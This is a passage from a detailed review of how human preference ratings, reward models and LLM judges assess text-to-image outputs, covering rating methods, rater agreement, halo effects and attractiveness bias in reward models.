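The reward model that Ma and colleagues trained, also called HPSv3, learns from answers to different questions as well as from judgments that combine different qualities. Of its roughly 1.52 million training pairs, 652,000 come from the new dataset, HPDv3, 250,000 from HPD v2, 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageRewardDB, and 150,000 from choices that users of the image generator Midjourney made for themselves. Fewer than half the labels therefore come from raters who were asked the question in HPSv3's own instructions. Ma and colleagues report that the mix predicts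 people's choices better, but it also makes a high score harder to interpret.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, took the approach closest to the psychologists'. For their dataset, MHP, raters score both images in a pair from 1 to 5 on each of four scales:

- Aesthetics covers composition, light, colour, style and atmosphere.
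- Detail quality covers texture, blur and distorted faces or hands.
- Semantic alignment is instruction fidelity: the right things in the right number and place, with nothing missing or added.
- The overall score combines these with the rater's subjective preference.

No rule of precedence is necessary for the first three. For the overall score, raters choose their own weights.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how often existing automatic scores picked the image that raters had scored higher on each scale. Random guessing would pick that image about half the time.

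| Automatic score | Aesthetics | Semantic alignment | Detail | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 68.1% | 82.7% | 61.7% | 63.7% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 82.9% | 69.4% | 60.3% | 62.9% |
| ImageReward | 74.8% | 75.3% | 58.3% | 67.5% |
| PickScore | 71.0% | 70.9% | 56.7% | 69.5% |

CLIP predicts ratings of alignment much better than ratings of aesthetics, as a text-matching score should, and the aesthetic predictor does the reverse. This is the pattern that Campbell and Fiske looked for, and it is good evidence that raters can distinguish fidelity from appeal when asked about each. The evidence is a little stronger because the aesthetic predictor is built on a version of CLIP, and a shared base would tend to make the two scores agree.

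PickScore and ImageReward predict instruction fidelity and appeal about equally well, so a high score from either is weak evidence about which of the two an image has. The published table also has rows for HPS and HPS v2, but they are identical almost to the last digit, which looks like a copying error. All four scores predict detail poorly, which suggests that appeal isn't a single quality either.

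CLIP's 68.1% on aesthetics is still well above chance. That could reflect a real link or a halo effect, and the MHP data can't distinguish the two because the same people gave all four scores.

### Which raters and votes survive

Each group also filtered its raters, and most of them discarded or redid some of the work.

| Dataset | Raters per comparison | Screening | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
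| Pick-a-Pic | The user alone | Login, limits on votes, bans for voting too fast or making sexual images | 68.0%, outsiders guessing the user's choice |
| HPD v2 | 1 for training, 10 for testing | Trial ranking of 300 groups, no fixed pass mark, 61% hired | 61.6% to 93.1%, depending on the generators |
| ImageRewardDB | 1, plus an inspector | Agreement with researchers and other raters | 65.3% between raters |
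| MHP | 3, averaged | Agreement with the majority, inspection of 20% | — |
| HPDv3 | 9 to 19 | At least 16 of 20 test pairs right, as judged by artists | 76.5% |

Most of the screening tests compare a new rater's judgments with those of researchers, professional artists or the other raters. This removes careless raters, but also careful ones who weigh the qualities differently. Wu and colleagues allowed for this by hiring some raters who did badly on the trial but could explain their decisions. They admit that it is usually hard to tell whether a disagreement is noise or a difference in aesthetic standards.

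Ma and colleagues cite their 76.5% agreement, compared with 59.9% for HPD v2, as a sign of better annotation. But in the table that Wu and colleagues published, agreement is above 61% for every pair of generators, so the two groups must have calculated it differently. Agreement also depends on the images. It was 93.1% when HPD v2's raters compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, and 65.2% when they compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with its predecessor, version 1.4.

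For training, Ma and colleagues kept only newly annotated pairs on which confidence in the raters' verdict exceeded 95%. This probably discards many of the most informative cases. Suppose a filter keeps a pair only if nine raters are unanimous. If one image is better in every respect and each rater has a 95% chance of choosing it, the pair is kept about 63% of the time ($0.95^9$). If one image is prettier, the other is more faithful, and 60% of people would choose the prettier one, the pair is kept about 1% of the time ($0.6^9 + 0.4^9$). The model then learns mostly from pairs in which the same image is both prettier and more faithful, and gets little evidence about what people want when they have to choose between the two qualities.

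### Four ways to ask about prompt match

Asking only about fidelity removes the problem of precedence, but the form of the question still matters. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024). In their study, 40 people spent a total of 2,675 hours giving about 108,000 answers about images from four generators: Imagen, Muse, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5). All four generators are now old, so their ranking is only of historical interest, but evaluators still use the same kinds of questions.

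The prompts came in two sets of about 1,000. Gecko(R) is a balanced sample from existing collections. Wiles and colleagues wrote most of Gecko(S) with the help of a language model, to test particular skills such as counting, colour and lettering. Three raters judged each image or pair in each of four ways:

- On the five-point scale, they answered "How consistent is the image with the prompt?" from 1 to 5, or chose "Unsure".
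- Word by word, they marked each word of the prompt as aligned, not aligned or unsure. This took only about 30 seconds longer per image than the five-point scale.
- With yes/no questions, they checked a list of details that software had generated from the prompt. They could also mark a question as invalid, subjective or impossible to answer.
- Side by side, they saw images from two generators and chose the one more consistent with the prompt, or "Unsure". The majority verdict counted.

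Wiles and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed among raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. These are the mean scores on Gecko(R), on a scale from 0 to 1, with alpha in brackets:

| Generator | Five-point scale | Word by word | Yes/no questions |
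|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.60 (0.64) | 0.74 (0.81) | 0.84 (0.68) |
| Muse | 0.61 (0.78) | 0.84 (0.82) | 0.83 (0.72) |
| SDXL | 0.68 (0.76) | 0.87 (0.75) | 0.86 (0.57) |
| SD1.5 | 0.67 (0.36) | 0.86 (0.66) | 0.76 (0.66) |

Imagen comes last on the five-point scale, and SD1.5 comes last with yes/no questions. Both differences between the two models are significant at $p < 0.001$. SD1.5 also beat Imagen at that threshold in word-by-word ratings, while Imagen beat SD1.5 in side-by-side comparisons. At least two methods gave opposite results for three of the six pairs of generators. A developer could have published either result and accurately described it as human judgments of prompt adherence.

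On Gecko(S), by contrast, Muse ranked first and SD1.5 last under all three methods. Agreement was 0.67 to 0.72 for word-by-word ratings and 0.70 to 0.75 for yes/no questions, but only 0.56 to 0.59 on the five-point scale.

Side-by-side judgments are popular, but they were not very consistent. Agreement between raters (alpha) fell below 0.5 in 6 of the 12 comparisons (six pairings on each prompt set), with a low of 0.39 for SDXL against SD1.5 on Gecko(R). Comparing this agreement with that of the other methods is somewhat unfair to side-by-side judgments, because when two images are equally faithful, there is no right answer to agree on.

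Part of the reversal may come from how raters handled uncertainty. On Gecko(R), 43.5% of word-by-word ratings for Imagen were "Unsure", compared with 13.4% for SD1.5. Both generators worked from the same prompts, so confusing prompts alone probably don't explain the difference.

The yes/no questions also have a flaw, because the software that generates them can get the prompt wrong. For one prompt that ruled out cars, it generated a question about whether cars were present. Raters gave three of the four images full marks when judging word by word and on the five-point scale, but the same images scored 0.5 on the yes/no questions.

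Scores from different methods also correlated only moderately across images. Correlations between the five-point scale and the other two methods ranged from 0.51 to 0.67. Word-by-word scores and yes/no scores correlated 0.74 to 0.81 on Gecko(S), but 0.56 to 0.68 on Gecko(R). These correlations are only modest evidence that the methods measure the same thing. Since nobody rated appeal, the experiment can't show whether any of the four methods keeps appeal out of the scores.

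### Keeping only the reliable prompts

Wiles and colleagues tried restricting the comparison to prompts on which raters mostly agreed. They kept a prompt only if, for every generator and every method except side by side, its disagreement was less than half the maximum for that combination. They also dropped cases where every five-point rating was "Unsure", which left 531 prompts from Gecko(R) and 725 from Gecko(S).

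The selection raised agreement on side-by-side judgments in 11 of the 12 comparisons, even though those judgments had played no part in it. On the reliable part of Gecko(S), all the methods ranked the generators consistently. When Wiles and colleagues pooled both reliable sets, no two methods contradicted each other about which generator was better, though some showed a significant difference where others showed none. But on the reliable part of Gecko(R) alone, two of the three contradictions remained, including the one over Imagen and SD1.5.

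Keeping only the reliable prompts removes nearly half of Gecko(R), and those that remain may be easier. Raters disagree about prompts that need specialist knowledge, such as one for a bottle of Irn-Bru (a Scottish soft drink), and about subjective ones, such as "a futuristic sculpture". People ask generators for things like these, so a ranking based on reliable prompts is less informative about ordinary use, though it is more trustworthy for the requests it covers.

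Even on the pooled reliable prompts, the other three methods predicted the side-by-side verdict on a pair of images only about 71% of the time. Two methods can therefore agree on which generator is better while often disagreeing about individual images. This matters for reward models because they learn from individual images.

### Rating methods since Gecko

More recent work mostly supports asking about specific details. *NegT2IBench* (2026) focuses on prompts that rule something out. Its 36 annotators labelled 600 images element by element, with three people per image. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (which, like alpha, corrects for chance), was 0.73 on statements that something should be present and 0.60 on statements that something should be absent. Better questions can fix the problem with the cars, but people still find absence harder to judge.

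*Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) argues that the annotation method should fit the quality being judged. When raters scored visual flaws such as distorted objects on a five-point scale, alpha was only 0.39. Having raters paint over the flawed regions with a brush instead means they must locate each flaw and can't give a low score on a vague impression. With this method, alpha rose to 0.82, although the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.56 to 0.89.

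*TIT-Score* (2025) instead used side-by-side comparisons for long prompts. Its 15 trained annotators judged only which of two images followed the prompt better, with ties allowed, on the grounds that absolute scales are too subjective. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the low side-by-side agreement in Gecko. A long prompt can contain dozens of requirements, and a five-point scale may be too coarse to record how many of them an image meets. But a list of yes/no answers, unlike a side-by-side verdict, records which requirements the losing image missed.

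### Do detailed ratings train better reward models?

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that a reward model often learns no more from detailed ratings than from a single score. The study used about 5,000 images that people had rated from 1 to 4 for how satisfying they were for a particular purpose, such as a T-shirt or a slide deck. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 detailed attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or showed the right objects, and then combined them in a weighted sum.

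The direct model predicted held-out ratings better than the detailed model when both were trained on the same number of images. Its lead was larger when both had the same budget, assuming each extra attribute costs as much to collect as an overall rating. But people showed almost no preference between new images selected by the two kinds of model. The direct model's choice got 25.6% of votes, the detailed model's got 24.9%, and 49.5% were "unsure".

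In these comparisons, raters took 52.7 seconds on average to make an overall judgment and about 186 seconds in total to answer the eight questions about image quality.

A second experiment suggests that the detail didn't help in the first because nobody knew which attributes had driven people's ratings. This time, Collins and colleagues invented a definition of a good image, based on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A model trained on those three attributes beat one trained only on the final verdict. Adding more attributes barely helped, and training on the wrong ones made the model much worse.

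The negative result is not conclusive. AI models supplied the detailed labels, and errors in them could have hidden a real benefit. A weighted sum also can't represent a rule like HPD v2's, in which fidelity counts only when two images are about equally appealing.

MHP is a useful check because people gave all its ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on only the overall scores and another on all four scales. The first predicted the overall winner 73.5% of the time and the second 74.2%, so the detailed ratings added less than a percentage point. When predicting semantic alignment, the second model was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 70.9% for PickScore, which was trained on general preferences from a different dataset.

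The usual test also favours coarse feedback, because it measures how well overall preferences are predicted, and the most direct way to predict them is to collect them. But developers who want to know whether a new generator follows instructions better need separate ratings of fidelity, even if those ratings don't improve the overall prediction.

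## The same image pairs rated on seven scales

Zhang and colleagues found that raters could tell fidelity and appeal apart when asked about each separately. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) studied how much each counts when people who rate both also say which image is better overall. They collected seven ratings for every pair of images, first from people and then from LLM judges.

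The images came from 14 open models (the appendix lists 15), mostly versions of Stable Diffusion or models fine-tuned from it. The prompts came from PartiPrompts, a public test set. More than 40 people compared about 30 pairs each, so the study has roughly 1,200 pairs. On each scale, a rater could call either image slightly or significantly better, call them equal, or mark the question as not relevant.

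| Scale | What it compares | For the bicycle, the door and the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | Which image is more attractive | The evening sun is lovely |
| Object adherence | Whether the requested objects appear | There is a cat |
| Composition | Where the objects are, and how many | The cat is in the basket |
| Style | Style and colour details | The bicycle is red |
| Anatomy | Shapes of bodies and objects | The cat has four legs |
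| Artifacts | Stray sparkles and unrendered patches | No part of the door is blank |
| Overall | Which image is better | — |

Object adherence and composition measure instruction fidelity, and style mostly does too. Aesthetics measures appeal, while anatomy and artifacts measure some of both.

Correlating two qualities requires ratings of both for the same images. Suppose one dataset has 1,000 pairs rated for beauty and another has 1,000 different pairs rated for fidelity. A researcher could test how well a judge predicts each quality, but couldn't find out whether the prettier image in a pair tends to be the more faithful one, or which image raters prefer overall when one is prettier and the other is more faithful.

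ImageRewardDB and MHP already had separate scores and an overall score for the same images, so Parthasarathy and colleagues overstate their case when they call their dataset unique in this respect. But theirs splits quality more finely. It also avoids a problem with ImageRewardDB, where the overall question covers whether the image matches the text, so the wording creates some correlation between the overall and text-match scores.

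### How far to trust the ratings

The raters were AI researchers, who may notice artifacts that other people would miss. Each pair in the main dataset had only one rater, so it can't be used to measure how often two people agree about a pair. Parthasarathy and colleagues instead computed Krippendorff's alpha over the ratings each model received. Alpha was well above zero on all seven scales, though lower for style and artifacts. This is only weak evidence that the ratings of individual images are reliable, because raters can agree about a model without agreeing about each of its images.

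Agreement between raters about individual images can be very poor. In a pilot for *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), crowd workers rated 200 images, half of them real photographs. With one wording of the questions, agreement (alpha) was 0.07 on how well the image matched the text and 0.18 on realism.

Parthasarathy and colleagues also computed Elo ratings from the overall verdicts and compared them with those of ImgSys, a much larger public arena for image generators. The correlation was 0.87, but with 14 models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.63 to 0.96. This suggests that the researchers' overall taste was fairly typical, but it is not evidence about their ratings on the six specific scales.

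The other check is more useful because it covers the specific scales. On a subset of the data, college students' ratings correlated with the researchers' at 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the scale. Cohen's kappa, which measures exact agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.34 to 0.70.

Asking for comparisons was also sensible. *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* found that when eight experts scored images one at a time, the rankings derived from their scores agreed poorly with the same experts' direct comparisons.

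### Does object adherence matter to people?

People's overall ratings correlated strongly with aesthetics, and also with anatomy, artifacts, composition and style. Object adherence was the exception. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that having the right objects may matter relatively little to people.

This does not extend to fidelity in general. Composition, which covers the position and number of the requested objects, is also a form of fidelity, and it did correlate with the overall rating. People who cared where an object was placed would presumably also care whether it was in the image at all.

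A more likely explanation is that the two images in a pair seldom differed in which objects they contained. Imagine a rater who always rejects an image with a missing object and otherwise picks the prettier one. Let $q$ be the share of pairs in which exactly one image lacks an object, and suppose that beauty is unrelated to which image it is. Score each verdict, and each comparison of beauty, as +1 or −1 according to which image wins, and score object adherence the same way, with 0 for a tie. The correlations are then

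$$r(\text{objects, overall}) = \sqrt{q}, \qquad r(\text{beauty, overall}) = 1-q$$

If an object is missing in 10% of pairs, object adherence correlates 0.32 with the overall verdict and beauty correlates 0.90. The rater seems to care mostly about beauty, even though a missing object always decides the verdict. Object adherence has the higher correlation only if an object is missing in more than about 38% of pairs.

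The models plausibly differ little in object adherence, since some prompts are as simple as "a tiger standing by some flowers" and several of the models are fine-tuned from SDXL. Their images may differ more in finish than in whether the tiger appears. Counting how often raters marked the images as equal on object adherence would test this.

The scales also cover different pairs. Raters often marked style and artifacts as not relevant, so those two scales mainly cover pairs where there was something to judge. Object adherence applies to almost any prompt, so pairs in which both images contain every requested object weaken its correlation.

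Fidelity seems to matter more where it varies more. *TIQA* (2026) studied images containing text, which generators often get wrong. Even among images that one generator made for one prompt, those with better lettering usually had higher overall ratings, with a mean rank correlation of 0.51. Garbled letters are also ugly, so fidelity alone doesn't explain this correlation. For the exam-style prompts in *GenExam* (2025), GPT-5's grades for correctness predicted experts' overall ratings almost as well as grades that also counted visual plausibility.

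The study shows that, among these models and prompts, an image's overall win is poor evidence that it contains more of the requested objects, which is a problem for anyone who wants to infer fidelity from a leaderboard. It doesn't show that people care little about fidelity.

### Seven answers from one person

Each rater filled in all seven scales for a pair on one screen, which makes a halo effect more likely. A good first impression could raise the ratings for style and anatomy, but would have less influence on a rater's judgment of whether the image contains a cat. This alone could make the vaguer scales correlate strongly with the overall rating and object adherence correlate weakly.

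A single general impression doesn't fully explain the ratings, though. If composition correlated 0.6 with the general impression and object adherence 0.2, and nothing else connected the two scales, they would correlate only $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ with each other. But raters did associate composition with object adherence, "strongly" according to the 2025 preprint (the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 drops that word). The two scales therefore probably share something that has little effect on the overall verdict, which is modest evidence that raters treat fidelity as a separate quality.

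The way the images were made may also have raised the correlations. Parthasarathy and colleagues ran every model at 1024 by 1024 pixels for 50 steps, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned on images 512 pixels wide, and ColorfulXL-Lightning needs as few as two steps. Models used outside their intended settings tend to produce deformed and cluttered images, which would lose on aesthetics, anatomy and composition at once. Some of the link between composition and the overall rating may come from such failures.

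A cleaner test would be to correlate the researchers' ratings of composition with the students' overall ratings of the same pairs.

### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges

Parthasarathy and colleagues put the same questions to several LLM judges. These are the correlations with people's ratings for the two best:

| Scale | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | 0.38 | 0.34 |
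| Composition | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Style | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Artifacts | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Anatomy | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Object adherence | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Overall | 0.46 | 0.41 |

PickScore, which gives only an overall score, reached 0.50. Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that LLM judges and reward models align well with people on the overall rating. That seems generous, since a correlation of 0.46 means that GPT-4o's verdicts share about 21% of their variation with people's, and the students did far better.

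The two judges, GPT-4o and Claude, had similar overall accuracy but combined the qualities differently. Both judges' overall verdicts tracked their aesthetic ratings, as people's did, but Claude's also tracked object adherence, which people's did not. GPT-4o's ratings of the specific qualities were almost unrelated to one another, while Claude's aesthetic ratings were closely related to its anatomy ratings, and its composition ratings to its object adherence ratings.

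Parthasarathy and colleagues take this to mean that LLMs don't yet reason about these qualities as people do. Some of the difference may come from the procedure. The LLM judges rated one quality per prompt, while people saw all the scales together, so the judges had less opportunity for a halo effect. Random error in the judges' answers could also have weakened the correlations. But neither explanation accounts for the strong link between object adherence and the overall verdict in Claude's ratings.

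A separate test suggests that the judges sometimes reached their answers in another way. Parthasarathy and colleagues rendered 3D human bodies, half of them with joints in abnormal positions, and asked whether each was anatomically correct. GPT-4o was right 51.6% of the time and Claude 52.0%, about the same as guessing, while a person was right 78.2% of the time. The models tended to call running or kicking figures impossible.

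Yet both models' anatomy ratings of the image pairs correlated about 0.4 with people's. The two results are compatible, because generated images can have anatomical errors other than a bent joint. But the models may have relied partly on how good an image looked overall, which would fit the close link between Claude's aesthetics and anatomy ratings.

### Agreement on the total

Two judges can agree about which image is better for opposite reasons. Suppose that one judge gives appeal a weight of 0.8 and fidelity 0.2, and another does the reverse. If the two qualities vary equally and have a correlation of $\phi$ across the images, the judges' totals correlate

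$$r = \frac{0.32 + 0.68\phi}{0.68 + 0.32\phi}$$

The judges' totals correlate at 0.88 when attractive images are usually faithful too ($\phi = 0.7$). The correlation falls to 0.47 when the two qualities are unrelated, and to about −0.04 when they conflict ($\phi = -0.5$). A developer who checked an LLM judge against people on the first kind of images could conclude that it was an excellent substitute for them, then use it to choose between a pretty image and a faithful one, where it would be useless.

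People can also agree about the individual qualities but disagree about which answer is better overall. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), which concerns written answers, all seven people found one answer more qualified and the other more direct. Five preferred the direct answer and two preferred the qualified one.

### Newer judges

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and later models are better judges of images. Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *ImagenWorld*, had three people and Gemini 2.5 Flash score the output of 14 image models for prompt relevance, aesthetics, coherence and artifacts. They compared each person's scores with the average of the other two people's, and did the same for Gemini. These are the rank correlations:

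| Quality | Between people | Gemini and people |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt relevance | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Aesthetics | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Artifacts | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Overall | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Gemini did about as well as a person on everything but artifacts, which it penalized too little. It had an easier task than GPT-4o, since the images ranged from excellent to terrible. On text-to-image output from GPT-Image-1, the strongest generator in the study, Gemini's overall correlation with human ratings was only 0.39.

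In *ImagenWorld*, the overall score is the average of the other four scores, for both people and Gemini. This gives both the same weights, so the study can't show which quality people or Gemini would consider most important.

There is some evidence that appeal still affects newer judges' other ratings. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) tested five vision-language models on photographs that people had rated for quality. All five gave more credit for colourfulness and less for sharpness than people did. In one of the photo collections, people's ratings had almost no correlation with colourfulness (−0.02) but a correlation of 0.60 with sharpness.

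Newer judges can also differ sharply from GPT-4o in what they value. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), four judges compared human-written and model-written critiques of images. GPT-4o preferred the model's critique in 88.7% of 600 pairs and Claude Opus 5 in 51.3%, and the two agreed on only 52.4% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from different companies, agreed on 85.8%. According to the paper, the judges interpreted the critiques similarly but valued them differently. Replacing an old judge with a new one may therefore change which qualities the benchmark rewards, even if there is good evidence that both judges agree with people.

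## Attractive faces and ratings of image quality

Generated images usually differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference influenced a voter. Real photographs of faces remove one difference because they contain no generation errors. Mannering and colleagues used such photographs to test whether people rank a picture as better made when they find the person in it attractive. They then looked for the same effect in reward models and in the images those models help produce.

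### Ranking photographs as if they were generated

Each of 47 participants ranked 20 sets of four faces. Two faces in each set came from an image generator and two were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Participants believed all four were generated and learned the truth only at the end.

Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "your aesthetic preference". Fidelity here means realism and technical quality, not instruction fidelity, because there was no prompt to follow. The participants then rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

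The main analysis used only the two photographs in each set. If a participant rated the higher-ranked one 70 for attractiveness and the lower-ranked one 55, the difference was +15. Averaging these differences gave each participant one score. Scores would tend to be about zero if attractiveness were unrelated to the ranking, but they were mostly positive under both the quality wording (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic wording (p = 0.0006). They were larger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028).

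The raters were asked about their taste and reported it, so the aesthetic result isn't a mistake on their part. The quality result is more troubling, because an attractive subject doesn't affect how well a photograph is made. It looks like a halo effect that shrank but didn't disappear when raters were asked about quality instead of taste.

The evidence that wording matters is fairly weak. The test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056. Mannering and colleagues don't report how large the difference was, but if the two groups were about equal in size, their p-value implies that a random participant from the aesthetic group showed more bias than a random participant from the quality group about 66% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50% to 83%.

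The order of the questions is another weakness. People who had just ranked a face first may have rated it as more attractive to be consistent. An earlier experiment, *Too beautiful to be fake*, used the opposite order. Its 150 participants rated the attractiveness of 109 photographs, then heard that some were generated and guessed which. All the photographs were real, but participants were less likely to call the attractive ones fake. That makes it more plausible that attractiveness affects judgments of realism, although guessing what is fake isn't the same task as ranking quality. Mannering and colleagues could also check this with their existing data by comparing each person's rankings with the attractiveness ratings from the roughly eight other people who saw the same group of 20 sets.

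Photographs can also differ in quality. None in the study had been labelled blurry, but flattering light could make both the person and the picture look better.

### A lead of 124 Elo points

Mannering and colleagues simulated a leaderboard with two competitors to see how such rankings could affect it. From each set they took the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face, with average attractiveness ratings of 34.1 and 67.9. Both competitors started at 1500 Elo points and gained or lost points according to which face participants had ranked higher.

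| Wording | Photographs | Generated faces | Lead | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1441.3 | 1558.7 | 117 | 66% |
| Aesthetic preference | 1434.4 | 1565.6 | 131 | 68% |
| Both | 1438.1 | 1561.9 | 124 | 67% |

These are averages over 10,000 simulations, and the win rates follow from the Elo formula. The change in wording changes the win rate by only about two percentage points, so asking about quality would do little to protect a leaderboard when the gap in attractiveness is this large.

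Mannering and colleagues conclude that attractiveness can easily override realism. That is only true if people could see that the photographs were more realistic, because otherwise there was no visible difference in realism to override. An automatic detector rated the generated faces as more likely to be fake in 87 of the 100 sets, but a detector can pick up traces that people can't see.

A better test is to compare photographs and generated faces that are equally attractive. If the photographs win clearly, people can see the difference in quality, and the photographs lost in the main simulation because attractiveness outweighed quality. Mannering and colleagues varied the difference in attractiveness in a further simulation. The photographs' rating generally rose as they became more attractive relative to the generated faces, but the results were noisier because fewer pairs were available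 at each level.

They describe the simulation as showing a possible vulnerability, not how much any actual leaderboard is distorted, and the actual distortion would probably be much smaller. If one comparison in ten involved faces like these and the rest were evenly split, the overall lead would be about 12 points.

### Reward models and edited faces

Reward models learn from people's choices, so they might learn this bias too. Mannering and colleagues used an image-editing model to change 100 CelebA-HQ faces along each of 40 labelled attributes, such as attractiveness, age or the shape of the nose. They then correlated the strength of each edit with the scores that reward models gave the edited images. The prompt was always "a photo of a face".

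| Reward model | Correlation with edited attractiveness |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

Of all 40 attributes, attractiveness had the strongest correlation for MPS, the model trained on the MHP ratings, and for every other model except ImageReward, where it came fourth. It wasn't among the top five for CLIP, from which several of these models were fine-tuned, so the bias probably comes from the preference data.

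However, editing one attribute can change others. PickScore also correlated 0.56 with edits for youth and 0.51 with edits that added lipstick, and an edit for attractiveness may well make a face look somewhat younger and add some lipstick.

Results from generated faces also do not always hold for real ones. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened and darkened skin in small steps. On generated faces, the LAION-Aesthetics predictor gave clearly higher scores to darker skin. On 210 photographs, this effect disappeared and slightly reversed, and the main pattern was that a change in either direction lowered the score. PickScore gave strongly blurred photographs higher scores than the originals, so any higher scores it gives attractive faces could be partly due to smooth skin.

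Unedited photographs are the best check on the results from edited faces. Mannering and colleagues ran this check mainly on HPSv3, the only one of the five preference models trained partly on photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness labels in each of two collections. The bias therefore doesn't depend entirely on editing, but attractiveness accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores on these photographs. The higher figures for HPSv2.1 and PickScore come from edited faces.

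Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward is less biased because its raters' instructions put less emphasis on personal taste. Their own experiment makes this plausible, but the comparison between reward models adds little support. ImageReward also differs from PickScore and HPSv2.1 in its training images, its raters, and its base model, which is BLIP rather than CLIP. Its raters scored each image on separate scales before ranking, which may have slowed them down or drawn their attention to flaws. Any of these differences could explain its lower correlation. A fair test would randomly assign raters to different instructions for the same images, then train the same base model on each set of answers.

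The correlations tended to fall when the prompt was a description of each face written by a language model, and ImageReward's correlation disappeared. A general prompt such as "a photo of a face" contains few details to compare with the image, so appeal may have more influence on the score.

### Asking for an unattractive face

The most direct evidence that appeal can outweigh instruction fidelity comes from an image generation experiment. Mannering and colleagues gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise over 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score. A separate model, trained on people's attractiveness labels, rated the faces from 0 to 1.

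With optimisation, average attractiveness over 5,000 PixArt-α images rose from 0.15 to 0.87, and the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. The generator followed the request before optimisation but not afterwards. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt into account, so its score should have fallen. With SDXL-Turbo, attractiveness rose less, from 0.49 to 0.69.

This result doesn't depend on the small survey or on edited faces. Only the noise changed, so optimising the score must have caused the difference. The main weakness is the model that measured attractiveness, which agreed with people's yes-or-no labels for celebrities only 81% of the time. It could share some of HPSv2.1's biases, such as giving higher scores to smooth skin. But the faces in the paper's sample images are plainly more attractive, and a rise from 0.15 to 0.87 is too large to dismiss as random error.

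The faces also changed in ways that nobody had requested. A smaller test with 300 images used prompts for an unattractive face, an attractive face and simply a face. A classifier judged that 61 faces had changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger.

Training a generator on reward scores had a similar effect. Average attractiveness rose when Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a simpler face generator on PickScore. Such training is common. At least 10 of the 18 models on Arena's leaderboard of open image generators in August 2026 had undergone some form of preference training. Prompts for other images that go against common taste can cause the same conflict.

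### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues propose correcting the scores after a reward model has been trained. If $S$ is an image's original score and $A$ its predicted attractiveness, the corrected score is

$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

A computer chooses $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|S-\hat{S}\|^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat{S})$$

The first term penalises large changes to the scores. The second contains the mutual information $I(A;\hat{S})$, which measures how much knowing the attractiveness helps predict the corrected score, and is zero if it doesn't help at all. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on removing this dependence.

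They fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested it on another 9,000 from each. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. A correction of that size takes about a quarter of a standard deviation off the score of a face that is one standard deviation more attractive than average. Across the 20 combinations of four reward models and five generators, the remaining correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.11.

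The correction assumes that attractiveness should count only when the prompt explicitly asks for it. That is reasonable for a prompt describing a man with a beard and glasses, but less clearly so for a perfume advertisement, where the user probably wants a good-looking person without saying so. If the prompt asks for an attractive face, the correction penalises the generator for following the prompt, so someone has to decide when to switch the correction off.

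The correction also assumes that attractiveness is unrelated to quality. A badly drawn eye makes a face both less attractive and less well made, and the correction would remove some of the penalty for it. There are hints of this in HPSv3's original correlations, which were 0.35 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the five generators, and 0.09 for the much newer FLUX.2. PickScore doesn't fit the pattern, with correlations of 0.13 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.19 for FLUX.2.

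If developers fit the correction separately for each generator, a generator that makes every face very attractive keeps its leaderboard advantage over one that doesn't. Because $\beta_1$ can shift every score by the same amount, the first term keeps each generator's average score about where it was. To remove the advantage, developers would need to fit one correction to images from all the generators together.

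A lower correlation also doesn't prove that the corrected score measures quality better. To show that, researchers would have to check whether the corrected score agrees better with careful human judgments of realism or flaws.

### Sexualised images, stereotypes and lost diversity

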